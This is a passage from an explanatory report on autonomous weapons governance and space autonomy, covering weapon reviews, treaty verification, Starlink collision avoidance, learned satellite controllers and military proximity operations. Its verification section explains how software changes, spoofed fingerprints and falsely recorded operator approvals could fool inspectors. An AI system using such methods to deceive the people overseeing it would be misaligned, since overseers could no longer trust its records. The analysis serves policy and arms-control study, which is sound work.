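Small changes can reverse these results. If six ferries and fishing boats cross the square every hour, the expected number of wrongful attacks rises from 0.001 to 0.12. If the army confines its drones to a barracks yard for ten minutes, most of the danger disappears. The limits on place and time matter more here than whether anyone can explain the software, although an explanation might reveal that the figure of one in 50 is wrong for these waters. The dispute about how much explanation the law requires also depends on such cases.

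### Legal reviews of weapons that change

Limits like these often result from the legal reviews that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires, because a weapon may be lawful only in some circumstances. The state's lawyers would study the warship recogniser's test results and might approve it only for open water. These lawyers work for the government that wants the weapon, and outsiders usually don't see their findings.

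Practice is uneven, and Ukraine pointed out in Geneva that some parties to the protocol have no effective procedure while some states outside it do. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) called for a binding treaty that would include the draft's measures on reviews and testing. Britain expected more from states voluntarily exchanging their methods, which could give them some confidence in each other's standards.

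Learned systems make it hard to decide when a review is out of date. The December draft called for a new review after any change with a "significant impact" on how a weapon finds and attacks targets. Delegates argued over whether to replace "significant" with "substantial" or "material", and the provision was eventually dropped.

The choice of adjective alone would not have solved the problem, because small changes can add up. Suppose a state counts a change as significant if it raises the share of wrongful attacks by at least one percentage point, and each of eight updates in a year raises it by 0.3 points. The share rises by 2.4 points over the year, but no single update needs a review. Reviewers could avoid this by comparing each version with the last one they approved, rather than with the one just before it.

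The September definition creates another problem because it covers any weapons and components that operate together. Aurel Sari argued in EJIL: Talk! that a sensor might need an Article 36 review merely because it could feed data to an autonomous weapon. On this reading, the duty to review could extend to equipment that nobody bought as a weapon.

### Checking another state's software

To verify a treaty, a state would need information about other states' weapons, which a review of its own weapons does not provide. The CCW has no inspectors, and inspecting autonomous weapons would be unusually difficult.

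Suppose a drone attacks only if its software gives the target a tank score above 0.9 and an operator has pressed a key. A programmer could turn this supervised drone into an autonomous one by deleting the second condition. An army could do this to thousands of drones overnight, without touching the hardware, and undo it before an inspection.

Inspectors could use digital fingerprints to check whether the drones carried approved software. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, which changes completely if a single letter of the file is altered. A state could deposit this fingerprint of its approved software with a neutral body without handing over the code, which would meet part of Turkey's concern about trade secrets. Inspectors would later compare it with the fingerprint of the software on the drones.

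But a matching fingerprint proves only that two files are identical. Someone would have to read the approved code at least once to know that it waits for an operator. The drone's own computer would also have to report the fingerprint, and altered software could report the approved fingerprint. Security chips would make this harder, but the inspected state would probably supply them.

Numbers are another obstacle. If a state has altered 100 of its 10,000 drones, inspectors who examine 50 at random have only a 39 per cent chance of finding one:

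1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39

They would need to examine about 300 for a 95 per cent chance, and the state must not be able to choose which ones they see.

The definition adopted in September avoids part of this problem by covering what a system is capable of, whichever mode its crew selects. A drone with a setting that turns off human approval is therefore an autonomous weapon even if nobody uses the setting. It is less clear whether a drone is "capable" if it first needs a software update. If it is, the definition could cover almost any armed drone with a camera and a modern chip, and inspectors would be unable to use it to tell autonomous drones from other armed drones.

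Most rules of war work without inspectors, so difficult verification is not a decisive argument against a treaty. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and states have largely respected it. However, a blinding laser would leave recognisable injuries, while a drone strike leaves the same crater whether or not a human approved the target.

### Engagement logs

Because the crater is uninformative, some proposals focus on records. Utrecht University's delegation wanted states to keep operational logs from which they could "recount and review" how a weapon had functioned. For the tank recogniser, a useful log would contain the software's fingerprint, the limits its commander had set, the picture, the score of 0.936, and the time of every command and attack. The log would not explain the score, but it would let an investigator run the same picture through the same network again, which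 is the necessary first step in any explanation.

To make tampering visible, engineers can link the entries:

fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(entry *n* + fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

Altering an old entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. The owner could recalculate the whole chain, so the latest fingerprint has to go regularly to someone outside the owner's control. "Tamper-evident" is therefore more accurate than "tamper-proof".

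The method protects entries only after the system has written them, so software could record "operator approved" when no operator was there. Signing each approval with a personal electronic card would help an army catch a faulty program or a careless crew, but a government that wanted to deceive inspectors could issue cards to a machine. Attack drones also destroy their own memory on impact. They would have to transmit the log first, but in Ukraine jamming often cuts the link just before impact.

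Logs would be most useful to a state that wants to investigate its own attacks. Inspectors could also use them to identify nominal supervision without seeing the source code, for example if an operator approved 60 targets in three minutes, an average of three seconds each.

Logs are much weaker as evidence for other states, and armies will be reluctant to share records that reveal their tactics and the limits of their sensors. A neutral body could examine the logs in confidence after a suspicious attack, but it could not force a government to hand them over, and the government could plausibly blame jamming for a missing log. That excuse would be less plausible if many logs were missing, particularly if the gaps coincided with attacks that killed civilians.

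## Satellites that steer themselves

The Geneva talks concern weapons, but spacecraft have used autonomy mainly for routine work. Thousands of communications satellites now plan and carry out their own manoeuvres to avoid collisions. In 2025 engineers also let trained neural networks steer a small satellite and a robot on the International Space Station. None of these machines is a weapon, but a weapon in orbit would face the same short contact times, radiation and difficulties with testing.

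### How a Starlink satellite avoids a collision

Pultarova (2026) reports in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* that Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation, had more than 10,000 satellites by June 2026. They share low orbit with debris, dead satellites and other operators' spacecraft. In *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, who include engineers from SpaceX and NASA, explain how Starlink satellites avoid these objects.

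SpaceX sends each satellite's predicted path to a US Space Force squadron, which compares it with a catalogue of tracked objects every eight hours. The squadron returns a message about each object that will come near, giving the object's predicted position and its uncertainty. The search covers a large volume around the path, so the satellite also receives data on objects that would matter only if it changed course.

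About every ten minutes, the satellite recalculates its path for the next 48 hours. If it is about to drift out of its assigned place in the constellation, it plans a correction. It then checks the resulting path against the messages, and if the collision risk is too high, it alters the path and checks again until it finds a safe one. In the last 12 hours before a manoeuvre, only the collision-avoidance software may change the plan.

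This is a rule-based system, because the process Hejduk and colleagues describe consists of orbital calculations and fixed thresholds. Tricco, Almenar and colleagues call it AI in *The protection of AI-based space systems from a data-driven governance perspective*.

SpaceX (2026) told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator, that its satellites move if the chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, whereas the usual threshold in the industry is 1 in 10,000. At SpaceX's threshold, a satellite would make about 3.3 million unnecessary moves for each collision it prevented. Tommaso Sgobba, who heads an association for space safety, told Pultarova that satellites are "frequently dodging ghosts". False alarms on that scale would be unacceptable in a Patriot battery, but a satellite loses only a little fuel each time.

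The number of manoeuvres has risen steeply, according to SpaceX's reports to the FCC:

| Six months ending | Avoidance manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | More than 2,000 |
| November 2024 | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 |

The increase partly reflects a larger fleet and a lower threshold for maneuvering, so it does not simply measure growing danger. SpaceX lowered the threshold during the period to May 2025, according to de Selding's *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*. In 2022, Astronomy's *SpaceX defends Starlink over collision concerns* still put it at a 1 in 100,000 chance of collision.

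Each manoeuvre leaves some risk behind. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics, told Pultarova that it is about one in a million, and that Starlink may reach a million manoeuvres by June 2027. With those figures, the chance of at least one collision would be:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 per cent

Starlink satellites now move at a risk below one in a million, so Lewis's figure may be too pessimistic. If the remaining risk were one in ten million, the chance would be about 10 per cent.

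SpaceX told the FCC in 2021 that satellites plan these manoeuvres "without human input" and that people keep "an oversight role", according to slides quoted by Tesmanian. In the terms used for weapons, people are on the loop. They can switch off the automatic system on a particular satellite, but closely examining every manoeuvre would take a large staff. The latest total is about 1,140 manoeuvres a day. Checking each one for ten minutes would take 190 hours, or 24 people working eight-hour shifts. SpaceX could afford that, but people who approved harmless manoeuvres all day would probably soon stop checking them properly.

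### Moves that other operators cannot foresee

In spring 2021 a newly launched satellite from OneWeb, a rival internet company, was climbing through the orbits of SpaceX's Starlink satellites. The Space Force predicted that it would pass within about 60 metres of one of them on 3 April, with a 1.3 per cent chance of a collision. SpaceX wanted to wait for better data, because its satellites normally manoeuvre 12 hours before the closest approach. According to The Independent's *Elon Musk's SpaceX 'close call' crash suddenly becomes much more mysterious*, OneWeb needed longer to plan and asked SpaceX to turn off the Starlink satellite's automatic avoidance. SpaceX did so, and OneWeb moved its satellite.

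The two satellites passed 1,120 metres apart, SpaceNews reported. SpaceX denied that there had been a close call and said OneWeb had acknowledged underestimating the uncertainty in its own predictions. But OneWeb's complaint was also about predictability. The NZ Herald quoted Chris McLaughlin, OneWeb's head of government affairs, as saying of the automatic system, "We had no idea how it worked". Even if the risk was small, OneWeb could not plan safely until it knew the other satellite would stay on its path, and SpaceX had to switch off the satellite's autonomy to guarantee that.

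China made a similar complaint to the United Nations that December. It wrote that its crewed space station had moved to avoid a Starlink satellite on 21 October because the satellite was manoeuvring continuously and its "manoeuvre strategy was unknown". The United States replied that it had not estimated a significant probability of collision and knew of no attempt by China to make contact. China's foreign ministry said that its e-mails had gone unanswered. The Space Review's *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision* includes an independent calculation by the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell that the two would have passed within a kilometre of each other. The satellite was still climbing to its working orbit, so its manoeuvres were probably part of the climb rather than attempts to avoid the station.

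The European Space Agency also complained after it had to move a satellite in 2019 to avoid a Starlink satellite. According to SpaceNews, the Starlink satellite's automatic avoidance was not activated, so the case offers little evidence about automation.

To predict a Starlink satellite's movements, other operators need its planned path and a commitment about who will move, but they don't need its code. Under an agreement with NASA, SpaceX makes all the avoidance manoeuvres, while NASA announces its own planned manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and keeps to them. SpaceX also publishes its satellites' predicted paths every hour. These forecasts help, but a satellite's planned path can still change after the latest one.

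Hejduk and colleagues found that such arrangements fail when two highly automated constellations share an orbit. Suppose two satellites are due to pass dangerously close, and each one's software assumes that the other will hold its course. If both climb 200 metres, the gap between them stays the same, although each had calculated that it would be safe. Even if engineers could read all of the software on both satellites, the outcome could still surprise them, because neither satellite has the other's latest plan.

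NASA and SpaceX tested a remedy with Starling, a group of four small NASA satellites. Operators submit their planned paths to a shared service, which quickly identifies close approaches and lets one side accept responsibility for moving. NASA reported that a Starling satellite accepted responsibility for avoiding a Starlink satellite, then planned and carried out the manoeuvre by itself. The method depends on cooperation, and SpaceX complains that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither paths nor contact details.

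SpaceX has since found a way to detect some undisclosed manoeuvres. Its satellites carry nearly 30,000 star trackers, cameras that use the positions of stars to work out which way a satellite is pointing. The cameras also detect passing objects, and SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes a system that calculates orbits from these sightings and checks for close approaches within minutes. SpaceX opened the screening service to outside operators on 25 August 2026, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Expands 'Stargaze' Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026).

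In late 2025, another operator's satellite was due to pass about 9,000 metres from a Starlink satellite. Five hours before the pass, the other satellite manoeuvred without warning, cutting the predicted distance to about 60 metres. SpaceX's Stargaze tracking system detected the change, and the Starlink satellite planned an avoidance manoeuvre within an hour. Breaking Defense's *SpaceX unveils 'Stargaze' space tracking system* (2026) mentions a scare that December, possibly the same one, involving a Chinese satellite. Better tracking sped up detection of the manoeuvre, but could not have predicted the other operator's decision.

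### Learned controllers in orbit

InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram German research satellite, carried the first neural network to control which way a satellite points in orbit. Engineers trained the network entirely in simulation, using reinforcement learning (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025, *LeLaR*). They varied the simulated satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15 per cent and added sensor noise, so that the network would learn to cope with differences between the simulator and the real satellite. The network receives 39 numbers, including the satellite's pointing error and rate of turn, and sends commands to three spinning wheels once a second. When a wheel speeds up in one direction, the satellite turns in the other.

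They had not simulated some of the differences. The real wheels could take up to 20 seconds to respond after being switched on, sometimes ignored commands at low speed, and reported sudden jumps in speed that had not happened. Even so, in two series of tests in December 2025 the network brought the satellite to within one degree of its target in all 13 manoeuvres, while the satellite's standard controller did so in five out of 13. The comparison favoured the network, because engineers had tuned the standard controller for a mission that needed an accuracy of only 17 degrees. The satellite also measured its turns with its own gyroscopes, without an outside check.

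The simulator predicted the network's final accuracy better than its speed. In a series of seven turns, the satellite took an average of 66 seconds to settle, against 34 in simulation. By the formula for clean test records, thirteen successes support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 21 per cent, even if each turn counts as an independent trial.

The US Naval Research Laboratory tried a learned controller on the space station on 27 May 2025. For the experiment, APIARY, Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) trained a network to fly Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres wide that moves through the station's air with electric fans. Astrobee completed eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes, including undocking, turning and moving sideways. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (2025) reports that the robot stopped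 short of its half-metre target when undocking, but within the allowed margin.

The robot's first attempt to redock failed. Its position error exceeded a set limit, so the software automatically switched to the standard controller, which held the robot still. A person then started a second attempt, which succeeded even though the ground had lost the robot's signal. Chapin and colleagues suspect that the station's movement caused the robot to misjudge its position, but they could not determine the cause from the data.

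Both experiments used runtime assurance. On InnoCube, a separate monitor would have switched off the network if the satellite had turned faster than 20 degrees a second or its wheels had exceeded their speed limits, but it never had to. Switching off the network would have been safe because InnoCube can tumble freely and still collect enough sunlight. A satellite a few metres from another would need a backup that could steer it away.

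### How long a ground station can see a satellite

InnoCube's first tests had to fit into the minutes when it was above a ground station's horizon. It orbits at about 520 kilometres and takes about 95 minutes to go round the Earth. For a satellite that passes directly overhead, the length of the contact follows from the angle θ at the Earth's centre between the station and the point where the satellite rises:

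cos θ = Earth's radius ÷ orbit's radius = 6,371 ÷ 6,891, so θ ≈ 22.4 degrees

longest contact = (2 × 22.4 ÷ 360) × 95 minutes ≈ 11.8 minutes

This leaves out the Earth's rotation but matches the maximum of about 12 minutes that Djebko and colleagues reported. If hills or buildings block the lowest ten degrees of sky, the contact lasts under eight minutes. Most passes are also shorter because the satellite does not fly directly overhead, and on many of its 15 daily orbits it never comes into view. Five passes averaging eight minutes would give 40 minutes of contact a day, or about 3 per cent of the time.

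For the remaining 97 per cent of the time, operators with one ground station cannot stop or correct a satellite. InnoCube's engineers first ran their network live during a pass. Later they uploaded lists of commands and let the network run unsupervised for up to 15 minutes, during which only the on-board monitor could stop it.

Relay satellites can make contact almost continuous. Three of them, spaced evenly in geostationary orbit, can together cover nearly all of an orbit 520 kilometres up. A signal from the ground travels about 36,000 kilometres up to a relay and about 35,000 back down to the satellite, which takes roughly a quarter of a second. An operator could see a picture and send a reply with only about half a second of added delay.

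Hejduk and colleagues argue that with such contact, it no longer matters whether the computer planning a manoeuvre is in orbit or on the ground. Its location doesn't affect human control either, since that control then depends on whether a person must approve the manoeuvre. SpaceX suggested that in the late-2025 case, its satellite might not have avoided the other one in time if it had needed human approval. Waiting for approval would be a serious problem for an operator with one ground station, because the satellite might not pass over it again for hours. With a relay, five hours would have been plenty of time for a person to decide.

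But if two objects are ten seconds from a head-on collision, a person using a relay has about nine and a half seconds to understand the situation and respond. An enemy may also jam or destroy the relays. A military satellite that has to keep working without them would need instructions for acting alone, like a Ukrainian drone that loses contact with its pilot.

### What makes prediction harder in space

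*Visionary Versus Reactionary*, a UNIDIR report on AI and space security (Bratu and Azcárate Ortega, 2025), argues that space offers few opportunities to train AI and that the powerful chips AI needs do not yet tolerate radiation well enough. Training data are scarcer for some tasks than for others. Starlink produces records of more than a thousand avoidance manoeuvres a day, which could help train a system to plan them. But collisions between satellites are extremely rare, and so are records of what a satellite does when another deliberately approaches it. Engineers have to simulate these encounters, and a system trained on the simulations may learn the simulator's mistakes.

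Radiation can change the software after it has passed its tests. A charged particle can flip a bit in memory from 0 to 1. If a weight of 0.5 is stored in the usual 32-bit format, flipping the last bit changes it by less than one part in eight million, but flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A satellite can detect such damage by checking the stored weights against a digital fingerprint, or by keeping three copies and using the value that two of them share. These checks can miss a fault that occurs while the processor is calculating.

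Engineers also have to work with limited computing power. InnoCube's computer runs at 40 megahertz with 256 kilobytes of memory, and takes 38 milliseconds to run the network once. Even a DARPA spacecraft intended to repair other satellites has only five 800-megahertz computers, according to Chapin and colleagues. These limits rule out many large image-recognition networks, but small networks are easier to analyse. In 2017, Guy Katz's team proved properties of networks with 300 units. InnoCube's network has only 192 units in its hidden layers, but it uses a different kind of unit and would need different methods of proof.

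When a machine in orbit fails, investigators usually have only the data it transmitted. SpaceX's latest report lists four failed satellites, each with the cause "suspected hardware failure". According to the report, engineers have identified the sensitive components and removed them from future designs, but they could not take the failed satellites apart to confirm this. Ukrainian investigators who found readable code in a Russian drone had better evidence than most satellite engineers get. Chapin and colleagues could not establish why the docking failed on the space station, even though the robot survived and cameras filmed the test.

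### What makes it easier

A dead satellite is much easier to predict than a lorry on a battlefield, which can turn at any crossroads, because gravity almost completely determines the satellite's path. Orbit also has no trees, smoke or passing tractors to confuse a sensor. An algorithm that only has to calculate where a piece of debris will be tomorrow therefore has a simpler task than the tank recogniser.

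Small errors still grow. Thin air slows satellites in low orbit, and its density changes with the Sun's activity. An error in a satellite's average altitude also gives the wrong speed, so the satellite gets ahead of its predicted position or falls behind it:

error along the path after one orbit ≈ 3π × error in altitude

If the altitude is wrong by 10 metres, the satellite will be about 94 metres from its predicted position after one orbit and 1.4 kilometres after a day. The prediction is accurate enough to find the satellite with a telescope, but not to be sure that it will miss another satellite. A satellite's motion also stops being regular when it uses its engine, because its next position then depends on commands from its operator or software.

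### Testing UNIDIR's imagined collision

Bratu and Azcárate Ortega describe a hypothetical satellite with an AI system for avoiding debris. The system malfunctions, by accident or because someone has tampered with it, and miscalculates the path of a nearby piece of debris. The satellite manoeuvres unnecessarily into the path of a working satellite and collides with it.

Starlink's record offers a partial test. In the half-year to May 2026, SpaceX counted 22 events in which a satellite failed to reduce a collision risk as intended:

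| Cause | Events |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking of the other object | 12 |
| Newly launched objects without adequate screening or predictions | 5 |
| Outage of the website that supplies warning messages | 3 |
| Missing or inaccurate path from another satellite's operator | 2 |

SpaceX attributes none of them to a fault in its algorithm. This supports the UNIDIR report's warning about incomplete data more than its story of a malfunctioning AI. However, SpaceX compiled the list itself and counted only failures to reduce a risk, so the list would omit an unnecessary manoeuvre that ended safely.

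A collision like the one in the story would also take bad luck. Suppose a mistaken manoeuvre puts a satellite at a random point in a square kilometre just as another satellite crosses it, and the two collide if their centres come within ten metres:

chance of collision = (π × 10²) ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.03 per cent

That is about one in 3,200, and most mistaken manoeuvres would not bring the satellite near another one. But 0.03 per cent is also about a thousand times the collision risk at which a Starlink satellite moves, and a fault in shared software could send many satellites the wrong way at once.

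The UNIDIR report also warns that AI systems often assume the future will resemble the present. Starlink's software partly avoids this by recalculating every ten minutes, but this is of limited use if the data on other objects is hours old. The forecast of a 9,000-metre miss was reasonable until the unannounced manoeuvre in late 2025 proved its underlying assumption wrong.

The warning about tampering is plausible, because a satellite that acts on messages from outside can be misled by false ones. An attacker would find it difficult to cause a particular collision, since they would need to know both objects' paths very precisely and hide the danger from the satellite's other checks. It would be easier to trigger many useless manoeuvres. An independent source of tracking data, such as the star trackers, would make either attack harder.

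Bratu and Azcárate Ortega's last concern is that a black-box AI would make it hard to trace a decision to its source after a collision, and so to establish who was at fault. Starlink's present system should cause less difficulty because it is rule-based. SpaceX's engineers could probably use the messages a satellite received and a record of its calculations to work out why it moved. The other satellite's operator would need SpaceX's help to do the same. The concern applies more strongly to a learned controller like InnoCube's. A complete record would show the network's inputs and the command it gave, but not why those inputs produced that command.

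## Satellites that approach other satellites, and weapons already in orbit

In a proximity operation, one satellite deliberately approaches another or stays near it. American, Chinese and Russian military satellites do this regularly, and a satellite that can inspect or refuel another could often damage it too. In September 2026 the United States acknowledged for the first time that it has weapons in orbit, but it has not disclosed what they can do without human involvement.

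### What the United States announced

On 14 September, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink told a conference near Washington that the Space Force "now has on-orbit space control weapons" that can defend American forces against hostile action. *Meink Reveals Space Force Has On-Orbit Space Control Weapons* (Albon, 2026) calls the statement the Pentagon's most direct acknowledgement yet that it operates offensive capabilities in space. When asked for more detail, Meink said the phrase was "very well thought out" and that he would only repeat it (Smith, 2026, *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons*).

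Meink would not say whether the weapons destroy satellites or only interfere with them, or whether the Space Force had tested them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Space Force reveals it has weapons in orbit at Pentagon conference*. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a research group that tracks such weapons, guessed that he meant jammers. Aviation Week's *U.S. Puts Its Orbital Weapons On The Record* (2026) called them "coorbital", meaning they attack from an orbit close to their target's. They could be both, since a jammer can work from a nearby orbit.

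"Defending" could include attacking satellites. *US Space Force says it operates weapons in orbit* (Dinner, 2026) reports that the Space Force spoke of "space-enabled attacks". If an enemy uses a satellite to find American ships for its missiles, the Space Force could defend the ships by jamming the satellite.

No official has said that the weapons are autonomous. In the same speech, Meink said the United States was adding more autonomous systems (Catalini, 2026, *US acknowledges for the first time that it has deployed weapons*), but he is not reported to have been talking about the weapons in orbit. If the weapons are jammers, they might not need the Pentagon's senior review even if they are autonomous, because Directive 3000.09 exempts non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons used against equipment.

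The announcement followed *Ensuring American Space Superiority* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. The order required the government to be able to "detect, characterize, and counter threats" to American interests from the lowest orbits out to the Moon, and gave officials 180 days to put a space security strategy into effect. It does not mention autonomy. Characterizing threats is probably the hardest of the three tasks, because it means working out what another country's satellite is for.

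### Who approaches whom

The United States has flown inspection satellites called GSSAP since 2014. They drift slightly above and below the geostationary belt and observe the satellites they pass. According to the Secure World Foundation, tracking data from a Russian-run network show hundreds of manoeuvres and close approaches to more than a dozen working satellites, including China's SJ-20. Some passes were as close as 10 to 15 kilometres. The foundation found no evidence that American satellites had damaged or disabled others in this way.

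China practises inspecting and docking with satellites in orbit, and probably refuelling them. In January 2022 its SJ-21 satellite towed a dead Chinese navigation satellite out of the geostationary belt. This cleared debris, but the same method could be used to remove someone else's satellite. Samson (2026), in *Chinese Military and Intelligence Rendezvous and Proximity Operations Fact Sheet*, finds no strong public evidence that these programmes have tested or deployed weapons.

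The evidence about Russia is more worrying. Its two Luch satellites, which have links to the FSB security service, have followed satellites that Western armed forces use. European military officials fear that Russia could use what it has learned to interfere with those satellites or even take control of them, according to Meduza (2026). Russia has also practised flying much closer to its own satellites, and on 28 April 2026 two of them stayed about three metres apart, as *'Whatever Russia is testing, it's sophisticated'* reported from a tracking company's data. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* describes a Russian satellite that ejected an object near another Russian satellite, which the Space Force considers a weapon test.

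Japan, France, India and Germany are planning or building escort, or "bodyguard", satellites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report Highlights Global Trend Toward ‘Bodyguard’ Satellites*. The British startup Shield Space has proposed a swarm of up to 100 autonomous cubesats, which are small satellites built from standard cubes. The company says the swarm would cost under £100 million, or less than £1 million per satellite, according to *Drone warfare in space* (Piesing, 2026). The article's headline describes the satellites as "laser-shooting".

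| Satellites | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| American weapons announced in 2026 | Undisclosed | Operating; any tests are secret |
| American GSSAP satellites | Inspection | Operating |
| China's SJ-21 | Docking and towing | Tested |
| Russia's Luch satellites | Probably eavesdropping | Operated near foreign satellites |
| Russian satellite that ejected an object | Probably a weapon | Tested, according to the United States |
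| Japanese, French, Indian and German escorts | Protecting other satellites | Planned or in development |
| Shield Space's swarm | Protecting other satellites | Proposed |

### An approach, step by step

An approach begins with radars and telescopes detecting and tracking the target. Software calculates the target's orbit from their measurements and flags any change. Much of this is automatic, and Starlink's star trackers now do some of it from orbit. People normally choose which satellite to approach.

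The visitor then has to match the target's orbit. The expensive part is usually matching the orbital plane, the tilted sheet of space in which a satellite circles the Earth. Turning that plane by an angle θ requires a change in speed of:

2 × orbital speed × sin(θ ÷ 2)

A satellite moving at 7.6 kilometres a second must change its velocity by about 133 metres a second to turn its orbital plane by one degree, but by only about 5.5 metres a second to climb ten kilometres. Operators can save fuel by launching straight into the target's plane, or by waiting while the Earth's uneven gravity slowly turns the satellite's plane. Starlink satellites plan and carry out their own smaller orbit changes, so a computer could handle matching the planes too, although people have plenty of time to do it.

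Next, the approaching satellite closes the distance, and a GSSAP satellite can do most of this by drifting. By the rule in the previous section, one satellite gains or loses about 3π times their difference in height on another with every orbit. A satellite 50 kilometres below the geostationary belt gains about 470 kilometres a day on the satellites above, an average of 5.5 metres a second. It can pass one after another with little fuel.

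Computers have guided satellites through the last few metres of an approach for decades. In 1997 two Japanese satellites carried out the first successful autonomous robotic docking, according to Secure World Foundation's *Commercial and Civil Robotic Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2024). Ten years later, in DARPA's Orbital Express mission, one spacecraft transferred fluid to another and captured it with a robotic arm, both autonomously, according to Secure World Foundation's *U.S. Military and Intelligence Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2024). But in both missions engineers had designed the two spacecraft to work together. An enemy satellite may be tumbling, has no markers to guide a camera and can move away. A neural network would be a natural choice for recognising its parts in harsh sunlight, so this step is likely to be hard to explain.

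Once it is close, the approaching satellite can photograph the target, listen to its signals, or disable it. *Counterspace Capabilities* (Azcárate Ortega and Samson, 2025) lists possible methods of disabling a target, including ramming, explosives, nets, harpoons, chemical sprays, robotic arms and jamming. It adds that such a weapon can lie dormant in orbit for some time, and that an ordinary servicing satellite becomes a weapon if its operator uses it as one.

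There is no public evidence that any satellite decides by itself whether to disable another. If people choose the target and software does all the flying, the system resembles a Ukrainian drone with terminal guidance and is not an autonomous weapon under the American definition. The flying software is the harder part to build, though, and once it exists, a programmer could add a rule for choosing targets without changing the spacecraft's hardware.

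### Eighty-three minutes or five seconds

How much a person can contribute depends mainly on how fast the two satellites approach each other. Suppose a defender notices a visitor 50 kilometres away. Ignoring the curve of the orbits, the time left is:

slow approach: 50,000 m ÷ 10 m/s = 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes

fast crossing: 50 km ÷ 10 km/s = 5 seconds

In 83 minutes, an operator can study pictures, wake a commander and telephone the approaching satellite's owner. Human approval is therefore feasible if the operator has contact with their own satellite. That contact is far from certain in low orbit with one ground station and no relay.

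In the fast crossing, human approval isn't feasible, even through a relay. Automation would not rescue the satellite by itself either. If its engine can change its speed by 0.05 metres a second every second, then a computer that reacted instantly would have moved it by:

½ × 0.05 × 5² ≈ 0.6 metres

That is less than the width of most satellites. An automatic weapon might do something useful in five seconds, but a satellite has to start dodging much earlier.

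People can often approve a dodge in advance, because a fast object that isn't using its engine is predictable for hours ahead. The danger is a late change of course. A sideways push of 10 metres a second, ten minutes before the crossing, moves an object in low orbit by more than five kilometres. A pass that looked harmless can therefore become a collision course ten minutes before impact, and the defender's sensors may not detect the push. General Douglas Schiess, now head of the Space Force, has argued that current tracking methods suit peacetime and not satellites that manoeuvre unexpectedly, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. He also wanted authority to move down the chain of command so that operators could respond at once.

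### Telling an inspector from an attacker

Most of the eighty-three minutes may pass before the defender has any sign of whether the approaching satellite will inspect its target or ram it. In either case, the satellite first has to find the target, match its orbit and come close.

Suppose both approach at 10 metres a second, and that the inspector can brake by 0.05 metres a second every second. To stop in time, it must begin braking at a distance of:

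speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 10² ÷ (2 × 0.05) = 1,000 metres

The inspector and the attacker can follow exactly the same path until they are one kilometre away, which takes 4,900 of the 5,000 seconds. If the visitor then fails to brake, the defender has 100 seconds before the collision and needs some of that time to measure the visitor's speed. A considerate operator would have an inspector brake earlier or aim to pass well to one side, but an attacker could do the same and turn in at the end.

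Other late signs include an arm unfolding or the release of a small object. Russia's Cosmos 2523 left its parent satellite at 27 metres a second, and The Space Review concluded from this speed that it could be a projectile. A later Russian satellite, probably from the same series, released a small companion that stayed within two kilometres of it for three days. The companion then moved to where it could observe an American intelligence satellite, and several times came within 20 kilometres of that satellite. Two satellites that look much the same from the ground may therefore have released a projectile and an inspector. A jammer or a laser gives even less warning, because it does not need to speed up or touch anything.

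In May 2026, four Russian military satellites launched in April moved into the orbital plane of ICEYE-X36, a commercial radar satellite that supplies intelligence to Ukraine. RUSI's *Checkmate?* (2026) described Russia's intention as unclear. Samson told Supercluster that, as far as she knew, Russian satellites had never before done this to a commercial satellite in low orbit. The US Space Force called the manoeuvres fuel-intensive. Each degree of plane change requires a velocity change of 133 metres a second, so operators rarely do it without a reason, and the move was very probably deliberate. But the fuel use doesn't show whether Russia wanted to inspect the satellite, jam it, prepare an attack or just frighten its owners, because each would have required the same amount.

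Governments also have reasons to hide their intentions. The Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief Volume 25 Issue 21* links the secrecy around China's Shijian satellites, the series that includes SJ-21, to a strategy of deterrence. The Aerospace Corporation (2022), an American research centre, warns that operators of small satellites can hide their purpose behind shell companies and harmless-sounding mission descriptions.

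A defender therefore has to predict what an approaching satellite will do without access to the rules that would explain its behavior or a record of past collision attacks. According to Azcárate Ortega and Samson, only non-destructive weapons have been used against other countries' space systems, so there is no example of an approach that ended in a collision attack. Such attacks would also be so rare that, as with Patriot, most alarms from even an accurate detector would probably be false.

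If an approaching satellite is autonomous, asking its owner may not reveal what it will do. The owner could honestly promise that the satellite is only there to inspect and still be wrong about how its software will respond when an escort satellite moves closer.

### How two automatic defenders could escalate

Suppose country A protects a communications satellite with an automatic escort, and country B does the same for an inspection satellite. Both escorts follow rules their programmers consider defensive.

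1. B's inspector drifts to within 50 kilometres of A's satellite to photograph it.
2. A's escort is programmed to block visitors, so it heads for the inspector at 10 metres a second.
3. B's escort is programmed to jam anything that comes within 10 kilometres of the inspector, so it jams A's escort.
4. A's programmers assumed that losing contact during an encounter would mean an attack had begun. A's escort loses contact and disables the inspector.

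If A's escort starts 50 kilometres from the inspector, the second step takes 67 minutes, which is long enough for people on either side to stop the sequence. The last two steps may take seconds. Afterwards, each government would have a log showing that the other side moved first.

This could happen with simple, readable software. Anyone who saw both sets of rules could predict the result, but neither country would show its rules to the other. With learned controllers, A and B might not be able to describe even their own rules.

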